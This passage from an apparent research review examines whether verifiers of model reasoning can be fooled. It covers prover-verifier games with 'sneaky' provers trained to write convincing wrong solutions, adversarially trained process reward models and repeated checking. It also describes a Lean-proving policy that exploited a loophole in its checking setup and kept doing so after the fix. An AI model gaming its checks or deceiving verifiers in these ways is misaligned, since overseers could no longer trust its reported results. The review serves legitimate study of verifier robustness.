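An audit covers only the texts its designers think to include. In the invented example, removing the explanation that cites all ten facts leaves three pairs, and the recall-only verifier ranks all of them correctly. Its selection error falls from 0.25 to zero, but it is just as easy to exploit. The real audit revealed this weakness because its designers had included padded texts.

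Whether a verifier scores too high or too low can depend on the texts it is given. Arunkumar V's LLM judge scored the audit's templates slightly too low, but it scored the explanations the policy wrote before training too high, at 0.884 on average when their true quality was 0.731. The team had expected the high scores to lead to exploitation, but they did not, probably because the judge still ranked the explanations well. A developer who relied only on the direction of the errors would have reached opposite conclusions from the two sets of texts.

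There is also some evidence that a verifier's errors become more common as the policy trains. In the earlier comparison of two rubric graders on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the weaker grader credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training, while the stronger grader showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi, who report these figures, recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at both the start and end of training, and testing the verifier with text written to fool it.

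Occasional access to a perfect checker may not be enough once a policy has found a weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that in the decimal-sum experiments, policies that would otherwise have stalled kept improving when the exact checker was used on every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

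## Does training on deceptive examples make a verifier sounder?

Training on deceptive examples makes a verifier harder to fool, at least for opponents like the ones it trained against. There is much less evidence that this protection extends to new or stronger opponents.

### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, one model writes both honest and deceptive solutions, and another learns to tell which are right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran such a game at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. The prompt told the prover to convince the verifier with either a correct solution (the "helpful" role) or a wrong one (the "sneaky" role).

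Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained against that verifier in both roles, using reinforcement learning.

Both models began every round from the same initial weights. The only change between rounds was the addition of new solutions from the latest prover to the verifier's training examples.

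The reward that worked best used v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

| Role | Final answer | Reward if v is positive | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | +v | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −v | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | +v | −1 |
| Sneaky | Right | −v | −1 |

The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one that scored well discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and never did the calculation. A later one answered a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, where a gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution set everything up properly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons and $100 per person instead of three gallons and $75.

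These verifiers scored whole solutions and learned only from whether the final answer was right. The experiment therefore bears on step-level verifiers only indirectly.

### Did the verifier become harder to fool?

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers that played only the sneaky role. They used three rewards: the one in the table, a variant of it, and the verifier's score alone. Over five rounds of the game, these attackers generally needed more and more training to find an exploit. After the first round, none of them found one within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Two of the three attacks could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the last round.

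A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The team suspects that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, which would fit the earlier evidence that models tend to miss errors like their own. But they did not tune the training separately for each size, so the training settings could also be the cause.

The choice of reward also mattered. One variant gave a fixed penalty to any solution whose answer did not fit the prover's role, and otherwise used the verifier's score as the reward. With this variant, attackers did not consistently need longer to succeed in later rounds, probably because the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles. Even a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier trained on such examples can do well by recognising the sneaky style, without finding any errors.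 With the better reward, the same kind of classifier was almost perfect at telling the solutions apart at the end of the first round, but close to guessing in the last.

Any verifier trained on deceptive examples from a single source could learn this shortcut. It would then score well on new examples from that source but miss the same errors in another author's style.

### Could people check the solutions?

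The main aim of the game was to make solutions easier for people to check. In the main test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgements in total. Half of the solutions they judged from each prover were right.

When the team trained a prover only to get right answers, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, which eventually became largely unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

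The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. People's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, but the pilot had only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have improved their accuracy, but fatigue could have lowered it, so the decline may not mean that the errors became subtler. If the effect is real, the deceptive solutions that fool a hardened verifier are also the ones people are most likely to miss.

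### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The prover-verifier game left the prover about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% when it was trained only for right answers (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax, and it may arise because one model has to find the answer and write a checkable solution at the same time.

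Kim and Lee split the work between two models. They train a solver only to get right answers, then freeze its weights. A translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions for the verifier and must keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, the translator receives the true answer so that it can argue for a different one.

They tested this with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, all old and small models.

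| System | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The split removed almost all the loss of accuracy, since the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The gap between the last two rows may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary prover may also have done badly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

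There is less evidence that the verifier became sounder. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong explanations in the second round than in the first, but the experiment had only two rounds and no human test.

The honest translator also has to defend wrong answers, because the solver is wrong 43% of the time. The reward was meant to discourage convincing explanations in those cases, but only partly did. Any explanation that scored below the average of its group of four lost 2 points. An above-average explanation of a wrong answer lost one point for each standard deviation it was above the average, which can be at most 1.73 in a group of four. Among explanations of a wrong answer, an above-average one therefore always earned more than a below-average one.

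The verifier in this system evaluates an explanation written after the solver has reached its answer. Its approval is therefore evidence about the answer and the explanation, but not about the solver's own reasoning, which the verifier has no access to.

### Deceptive steps

Adversarially Trained PRMs (APRM) apply the same idea to single steps. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025; ICML 2026), Juneja, Nathani and Wang trained a generator to corrupt steps from correct solutions and a PRM to detect the corrupted ones. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B and took turns training on MATH problems. The table gives their rewards.

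| Generated step | PRM accepts it | PRM rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Generator +1, PRM −1 | Generator 0, PRM +1 |
| Still correct | Generator −1, PRM +1 | Generator −1, PRM −1 |

Half of the PRM's training steps were original correct ones. The other half came from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM would still detect the kinds of deceptive steps that earlier versions produced.

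The generator's errors became harder to spot. One problem uses a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly found that the probability is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but averaged the two to get 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

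### Who decides that a step is wrong?

A program decides whether a generated step is wrong, mostly by comparing it with the original. The generated step must be between half and twice as long as the original and differ from it by a limited number of edits. The program then looks for differences in meaning, for example by comparing the formulas, evaluating them at sample values and checking the units. If the program finds no formula it can read, it skips the algebraic comparison and relies more on the wording.

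These rules limit what the PRM can learn. The generator makes only small changes to one step, so it cannot omit a step, adopt a wrong plan or restructure an argument. The checks are also weakest for steps written in words, where verifiers already tend to miss errors.

The rewards may favour a generator that exploits errors in the program's checks. If the generator writes a valid step that the program mistakenly marks as wrong, and the PRM accepts it, the generator earns +1 and the PRM loses a point. The PRM therefore learns to reject valid steps of that kind. Juneja and colleagues do not report how often the program's labels agree with expert judgement.

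The trained PRM still missed theorems used without checking their conditions. In one case, a solver applied the alternating series test to

Σ (−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n

The test requires the signs to alternate from one term to the next. Here the first three terms are negative, the next five positive and the next seven negative. The PRM accepted the argument and its conclusion that the series converges absolutely.

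The paper's own comment that this series converges conditionally is also wrong. The k-th run of terms with the same sign has 2k + 1 terms, each roughly 1/k in size, so every run adds or subtracts about 2 and the series diverges. Even people checking a verifier's verdict for errors can give the wrong label.

### Recalculating the gains

Juneja and colleagues report that APRM raised solvers' accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average over the strongest earlier PRM, ReST-MCTS, and by 5.3 points on problems unlike its training data. In this test, the PRM guided four solvers through five sets of problems. Several of the printed averages do not match the scores they summarise, and recalculating them gives smaller gains.

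| Solver | ReST-MCTS, printed | ReST-MCTS, recalculated | APRM, printed | APRM, recalculated | Recalculated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 | 1.8 |

APRM's average gain is 2.3 points. The paper reports the 5.3-point gain for JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, but its JEEBench scores show a gain of 3.1 points. The gain on OlympiadBench was 5.2 points. On MATH itself, APRM was 0.9 points worse on average, so the benefit does seem to come from unfamiliar problems.

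The errors also affect another of the paper's conclusions. Juneja and colleagues argue that PRMs trained on fixed data become less useful as solvers get larger, because with Gemma-3-27B, ReST-MCTS falls 7.6 points behind a method with no trained PRM. With the recalculated averages, ReST-MCTS is 2.2 points ahead.

Better solver accuracy does not establish that the PRM is sounder, because a PRM can help a solver by ranking ordinary attempts more accurately and still accept many deceptive ones. APRM also agreed best with human labels on part of PRM800K, but those solutions contain ordinary errors, so this result does not measure false acceptance under attack.

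Juneja and colleagues came closer to such a test when they used APRM as a reward to train Gemma-3-12B on MATH. The model's average accuracy on the five sets reached 56.9%, compared with 49.8% when only right answers earned a reward. But the APRM run also rewarded right answers, which can prevent or delay the collapse seen in policies trained on PRM scores alone. The PRM part of the reward was the sum of the step scores, a rule that caused early collapse in *Stop Summation*. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a policy would behave if APRM were its only source of reward.

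### Does the verifier learn to find errors or to be stricter?

A verifier trained on many flawed solutions may simply become harsher. Ospanov and colleagues trained two models on flawed olympiad proofs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for their Trojan-Bench project. The next table shows how far the models' marks out of seven were from the reference marks on average, and how well they agreed with the reference marks (kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

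| Model and setting | Average error before | After | Kappa before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reference solution | +3.23 | +0.27 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reference solution | +1.54 | +0.77 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without | +0.63 | +0.39 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without | −3.40 | +0.21 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

With a reference solution and marking scheme, training made both models less generous and better at telling good proofs from bad ones. Without them, training corrected the average mark but left agreement near chance. The 27B model went from marking 3.4 points too low to marking about right on average, but its marks were still almost unrelated to the quality of the proofs. The last two rows are closer to what a step-level verifier does when it checks a new proof.

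Even the gains with a reference may not carry over to new problems, because the training data included flawed solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the source of the human-made benchmark. It is also unclear from the paper whether these scores come from human-made or model-made flawed solutions.

### How many mistakes must a verifier make while learning?

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) mathematically studies the trade-off between soundness mistakes (accepting a wrong step) and completeness mistakes (rejecting a correct one). In its model, a verifier receives solutions one at a time, tries to identify the first wrong step in each, and then learns the correct verdict. The solutions can come in any order, even one chosen to cause mistakes.

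The learner starts with a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. If it follows the majority of the candidates that have been right so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that at least one remaining candidate rejects, so it can make up to |H| − 1 mistakes.

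Suppose one of 1,024 candidate verifiers is correct, and each candidate rejects a different single solution and accepts everything else. A learner that must be perfectly sound has to reject every new solution until feedback shows that the solution is correct, so it can make up to 1,023 wrong rejections. A learner allowed one soundness mistake can accept everything until it accepts the bad solution. That mistake identifies the correct verifier, so the learner makes no others.

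Few sets of candidates are that convenient, but a small allowance for soundness mistakes always helps a great deal in the worst case. Balcan and colleagues show that with k soundness mistakes allowed, the total number of mistakes m can be kept low enough that

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H|

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For 1,024 candidates, this gives the following limits.

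| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes in total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 9 | 10 |

In their method, a model keeps proposing a next step until the verifier accepts one, and the system answers "I don't know" if this takes too long. Wrong rejections mostly lead to more attempts or an "I don't know", while the rate of wrong solutions depends on how often the verifier accepts a wrong step (a soundness mistake). This is a reason to penalise false acceptances more heavily than false rejections, but APRM's rewards treat both equally.

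The theory also supports training in rounds. A verifier's own mistakes can lead to situations that would never occur with a perfect verifier. For example, a model might respond to a wrong rejection by proposing a different, faulty step. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where a verifier trained only on a perfect verifier's records never sees that step in training, and later either accepts it or rejects far too many correct steps. Training the verifier on the situations its own verdicts create avoids this problem.

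The guarantees are hard to apply to real verifiers. They require a perfect verifier among the candidates and a correct label after each verdict. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, each a candidate, so the majority method could make 112 billion mistakes before it was reliable. The results on guiding a model also assume that the model may react to rejections but does not train on the verifier's verdicts.

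### Average errors and worst-case errors

Most training reduces a verifier's average error, but soundness depends on the worst case. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the basic game, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, does not guarantee soundness in general. The best strategies in the game may not correspond to a sound way of checking, even when one exists. Kirchner and colleagues prove a more favourable result for their game, but only for idealised players, and acknowledge that real training may not find the ideal solution.

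Hammond and Adam-Day tested several versions of the game on Python programs, half of which contained a small bug that GPT-4o-mini had inserted. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Accuracy rose most when the verifier could question either one prover or two that could not communicate with each other. In both cases it was about 11% higher than for a verifier trained alone. Most versions also reduced the share of programs that the verifier judged wrongly in all ten attempts, which was the worst-case measure.

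Part of the gain in accuracy may come from a weak baseline, because a later change in the training method made the verifier trained alone much more accurate. The same change improved the worst-case results of every version of the game. But ten attempts per program give only an estimate of how often the verifier fails against these provers, and a different prover might expose other weaknesses.

### What happens when the opponent changes?

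The main limit of all these methods is that the verifier learns only from the attacks it sees in training. Kirchner and colleagues trained verifiers against provers whose only reward was the verifier's score. The verifiers became harder to exploit in the same way, but only sometimes became more resistant to attackers with other rewards. Similarly, the training against near-empty answers stopped the known examples from fooling the judge, but some new strings still could.

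APRM's missed conditions may be another example. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too small to write convincing errors about when a theorem applies, so the PRM never learned to detect them. In their tests, a larger generator improved results more than a larger PRM did. A verifier can therefore do well against a weak generator and still miss mistakes that only a stronger model would make.

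*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that many defences have not been tested against unfamiliar attacks. One of its examples is Adv-RM, which trains a policy to write poor responses that a reward model scores highly, then retrains the reward model on those responses. Adv-RM's developers did not test the retrained model against standard attacks. When Juneja and colleagues adapted Adv-RM to PRMs, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 76.1% with guidance from the resulting PRM, below the 80.7% it reached with ReST-MCTS. Adv-RM was designed for whole responses, so the adaptation may have put it at a disadvantage.

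A low acceptance rate in a deceptive test applies only to the strategies tested. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to hard science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with no special training for the task, could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. The difference could be due to chance, and the paper warns that testing two strategies cannot show how the verifier would do against every prover that adapts to it.

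A policy in training is such a prover, and it may also become stronger than any opponent the verifier has trained against. None of these experiments tested a hardened verifier against an attacker more capable than the ones in its training. Stronger attackers could be built for that purpose, but Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful models to mislead a verifier could also make them better at manipulating people.

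## Do repeated checks, checks of the checker and formal proof close the gap?

Each method closes part of the gap. Repeated checks catch errors that a verifier detects only some of the time, but not errors it never detects. Checking the verifier's reasons mainly stops it from reporting errors that don't exist. Formal proof lets a program check every inference, but someone still has to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning and that the checking setup has no loopholes.

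### Rejecting a proof if any check finds an error

A language model can give different verdicts on the same proof from one run to the next. Pessimistic verification exploits this by running the check several times and accepting a proof only if every pass accepts it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with a majority vote on olympiad proofs. Adding passes steadily improved the pessimistic rule's results but barely changed the majority vote's.

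A majority vote does badly because most passes miss a subtle error. Suppose a model finds a particular error in one pass out of five. Among eight independent passes, the chance that at least one finds it is 83%, but the chance that at least five do is 1%.

The drawback is that one mistaken objection is enough to reject a valid proof. In the table, a single pass accepts 27% of flawed proofs and 79% of valid ones, which are roughly the rates of GPT-5.5-xhigh on VerifierBench. The last column assumes that 30% of the proofs are valid.

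| Passes | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted | Valid share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 79% | 56% |
| Eight, overlapping so much that they count as two | 7% | 62% | 79% |
| Eight, fully independent | 0.003% | 15% | over 99.9% |

Requiring a proof to pass eight independent checks would almost eliminate false acceptances, but would also reject 85% of the valid proofs. If the checks' errors overlap heavily, this rule rejects fewer valid proofs but also gives much less protection against false acceptances.

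Huang and colleagues also developed a progressive version. The verifier first checks the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, this lowered the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted from about 34% to 18%, and the share of valid proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. The signal-detection measure d′, which reflects how well the verifier distinguishes valid proofs from flawed ones, rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9, so most of the change came from the verifier becoming stricter.

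Errors in the human labels may hide some of the benefit of pessimistic verification. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5's rejections that had been scored as wrong. Of these, 9 identified critical errors the human markers had missed, 9 identified minor slips and 2 were unfounded. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were unfounded. Under pessimistic verification, strong models therefore seem to reject fewer valid proofs than the scores suggest, but weak models do reject valid proofs. The review concentrated on rejections, so a flawed proof that both the markers and the verifier accepted would still count as a success.

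### How much do the checks overlap?

Using several different models does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each pair was the one most often chosen by 100 people.

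Kohli measured how closely the judges' errors matched and converted the result into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. The same measure for human annotators was 5.8. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

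All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, their label was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct labels. Gupta and Joshi, who cite this result, point out that nobody has tested such methods inside reinforcement learning.

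The task was not proof checking, and people often disagreed about the sentence pairs. The formula also describes averaged votes, so treating two effective votes as two passes in the pessimistic rule is only a rough guide. Repeated passes by one model probably overlap more than single passes by nine models.

An average correlation also hides the limit on what repeated checks can catch. Suppose a verifier always misses the error in 15% of flawed proofs and accepts each of the others 14% of the time. A single pass accepts about 27% of flawed proofs. Requiring a proof to pass eight checks lowers that to about 15%, and adding more checks can't lower it below 15%.

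### A trained verifier with eight passes

Kong and colleagues used pessimistic verification in the pipeline that grades proofs for *AdvancedMathBench*. They collected about 2,000 expert labels and trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B with GRPO. The reward came from the second model that scores explanations on VerifierBench, so a correct verdict earned less if the reasons for it were bad. In a separate check, that scoring model agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

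Most of the expert labels were for flawed proofs, which made the verifier reject proofs too often. To balance the labels, the team had the models that wrote the proofs repair them using the experts' corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 then checked the repaired proofs, and about 1,200 that passed became examples of valid proofs.

The table shows results on 94 proofs that the team kept out of training. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

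| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 0.75 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 0.85 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 1.00 |
| With extra expert labels | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 | 1.01 |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 1.63 |
| With eight passes as well | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 1.86 |

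The extra expert labels made the verifier stricter but hardly changed its ability to tell valid proofs from flawed ones. The repaired proofs improved that ability most, perhaps because a flawed proof and its repaired version differ mainly at the error. However, some of the repaired proofs may contain errors that both checking models missed.

The eight passes were far from independent. They reduced the share of flawed proofs accepted from 23% to 15%, whereas independent passes would have reduced it to less than 0.001%. The share of valid proofs accepted fell only two points from 81%, whereas independent passes would have reduced it to 19%. The eight passes were equivalent to about 1.3 independent passes on flawed proofs and 1.1 on valid ones. This much agreement between passes is surprising, because the team had chosen proofs on which the starting model's verdicts varied. Training may have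 made the verdicts more uniform.

GPT-5.5-xhigh had a balanced F1 of 70.6 on the same proofs, but without eight passes, so it is fairer to compare it with the trained verifier's one-pass score of 79.1. The trained verifier may also have had an advantage from seeing other proofs of the same problems in training.

The pipeline should do better on ordinary proofs than on these difficult ones. It accepted only 2.2% of gpt-oss-120b's proofs of doctoral-level problems, so it cannot have accepted 15% of the flawed proofs among them.

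### Asking different questions

If repeated passes overlap because they look for the same things, different instructions might help. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested this on small open models. They first examined how GPT-OSS-120B missed errors in olympiad proofs. In one case, it repeated an invalid combination of inequalities from the proof and called it correct. In another, it supplied a missing justification itself and accepted the proof. The second case supports the earlier suggestion that verifiers overlook gaps because they can fill them in.

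The team used the coding agent Claude Code to search for instructions that would prevent such failures. One instruction was to repair the proof and reject it if the repair needed real changes, which used the verifier's habit of filling gaps to find them. Another was to look for a counterexample to each lemma. The search produced 12 prompts. GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs with the strictest prompt alone, and in 137 when a proof counted if any of the 12 prompts led to the right error.

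Individual prompts rejected up to 37% of valid proofs, so rejecting a proof whenever any of these prompts produced an objection would have been too harsh. The team therefore ran a second search for a balanced set. The final set used one general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and a proof was accepted if it passed at least 8 of the 12 checks.

Running separate checks with different prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs. The share of proofs on which three complete runs gave the same verdict rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. Using the best single prompt 12 times did not match these results, and merging all the instructions into one prompt worked only about as well as the original prompt. The improvement therefore seems to need both separate checks and different instructions.

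On IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded proofs, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 checks still accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, though GPT-5.2 rejected more valid proofs. The team had tuned the prompts on some of these proofs, so the smaller model's result may be slightly better than it would be on new ones. Naik and colleagues conclude that frontier models are not essential for proof checking, which is reasonable for balanced accuracy but less convincing when false acceptances are the main concern.

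### Making the verifier justify every step

The strict step-by-step agent that Sun tested on 21 research-level proofs tries to rewrite each step in more detail without changing the argument, rather than directly judging whether the proof contains an error. For each step, it records which facts come from the proof, which from outside sources, and which are routine background. It must support every outside result with a proof or a precise citation and show that the result applies.

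Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" if its detailed version is complete, or "flawed" if the agent can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. The agent rechecks any apparent flaw before rejecting the proof. It also rejects the proof if it makes no progress on the open steps in five attempts in a row. The agent therefore cannot accept a step that skips reasoning unless it finds a justification for it.

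Two of the three valid proofs that the agent failed to verify were for the same problem, which described a matrix as positive semidefinite. Both proofs needed to divide by the matrix's diagonal entries, which can be zero under that definition, though specialists would normally assume they are positive. The third proof relied on another convention, that the group is linear. When Sun gave the agent a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, it accepted the proof.

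These rejections are arguably reasonable, because the proofs did rely on unstated assumptions. But strict checking will always reject some arguments that specialists accept, and the risk is greater for longer arguments. If an agent verified each valid step 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would accept only 61% of valid 50-step proofs.

The agent was also no more accurate overall than a simpler method. The same model, checking one sentence at a time without the detailed records, also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. It caught nine of the ten flawed proofs and accepted nine of the eleven valid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or serious gaps, although Sun suspects it had seen material about these public problems in training.

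### Checking the verifier's reasons

None of these methods guarantees that the verifier's objections are real. Meta-verification addresses this by checking the verifier's reasons as well as its verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) explains why this matters in training.

Their verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Initially, the reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's. The verifier could therefore receive full reward on a flawed proof even if the fault it listed did not exist, as long as its score matched the expert's.

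To prevent this, experts rated the verifier's explanations, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The team then multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows invented reports on a proof that an expert scored 0.

| Verifier's report | Score given | Reward for score | Rating of reasons | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
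| Invents an error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies the error but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no error | 1 | 0 | any | 0 |

With this reward, the average rating of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores did not change. The 0.96 may be too high, because the meta-verifier that gave the ratings had also supplied part of the reward in training.

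Meta-verification does little directly to prevent false acceptance, because a verifier that accepts a flawed proof raises no objection for the second model to check. Rewarding good reasons did raise the true negative rate (TNR) from 67.3 to 72.1 in Kong and colleagues' pipeline. But the second model there could compare the reasons with expert notes on the same proof, so it could detect when the verifier had missed the real error. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier was given only the problem, the proof and the explanation.

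### Improving the prover and verifier in turn

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. They repeated the following cycle:

1. The verifier trains on scored proofs, with meta-verification as part of its reward.
2. The prover starts from the verifier's weights and trains on the verifier's scores.
3. The improved prover writes new proofs, some of which the verifier finds hard to judge.
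4. The system checks these proofs many times, labels them and adds them to the verifier's training data.

Training also required the prover to assess its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to rate them correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment's score at 0.24. If the verifier scored a proof 0, the prover received nothing for rating it correct, but received 0.24 for describing the fatal flaw accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment received 1.

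In the labelling stage, the verifier wrote several analyses of each proof, and repeated meta-verification checked whether the errors they reported were real. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine error, the proof was labelled correct. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the team's quality checks found that the labels agreed well with expert judgments.

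This method can reinforce a verifier's blind spots. If every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as correct. A later verifier may then accept that kind of error more confidently.

The final system still scored well when human experts marked its proofs. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

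Experts marked the proofs, so the prover cannot have achieved these results by learning to fool its verifier. Training on a verifier's scores can therefore produce real progress when the verifier keeps improving too. But the experts marked only the highest-scoring proofs, so the results do not show how often the verifier accepted flawed proofs during training.

### Proofs that a program can check

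A proof assistant avoids much of this uncertainty. In Lean, a widely used one, an author writes a theorem in a formal language and proves it with commands called tactics. Each tactic must follow Lean's rules, and a core program called the kernel checks the completed proof. Confident wording has no effect because the kernel checks only the formal proof.

Lean also catches unstated assumptions. In the earlier algebra example, a solution divided both sides of x² = 7x by x and lost the answer 0. Lean would reject that step because it requires a proof that x is not 0, which is impossible without a further assumption.

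Lean can act as a step-level verifier during training. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) rewarded a policy for complete proofs and gave it a separate signal for each tactic. When a proof was unsuccessful, they treated the first tactic with an error and every later tactic as failed, because the later ones depended on an invalid step.

The training improved results modestly. With 64 attempts per problem, a model called STP-Lean went from solving 56.7% of the problems on one benchmark to 59.2%, but stayed at about 19% on a harder one. A tactic can pass Lean's check without being useful, so the model still needs a reward for finishing the proof.

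### A loophole in the checking setup

Even a reliable proof assistant can give misleading results if the program around it checks too little. The *LongCat-Flash-Prover* report (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) describes such a case in a 560-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of proofs that passed suddenly jumped.

The existing check confirmed that the code compiled and that the target theorem had not changed. But the model could still alter other material the result depended on, and the policy learned to exploit this. The team wrote a stricter check of the whole file, resumed training from step 80, and then compared the two policies on 1,024 training problems.

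| Policy | Passed the old check | Also passed the new check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the loophole | 97.6% | 27.9% |
| Trained after the repair | 68.6% | 48.7% |

About 71% of the first policy's apparent successes were invalid. The retrained policy passed the old check less often but produced many more valid proofs. About 29% of its apparent successes still failed the new check, so the policy still used the exploit after the reward for it was removed. The new check can detect only the loopholes its designers thought of.

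In this case the jump in the pass rate revealed the problem. An exploit that spread slowly could have looked like ordinary progress.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

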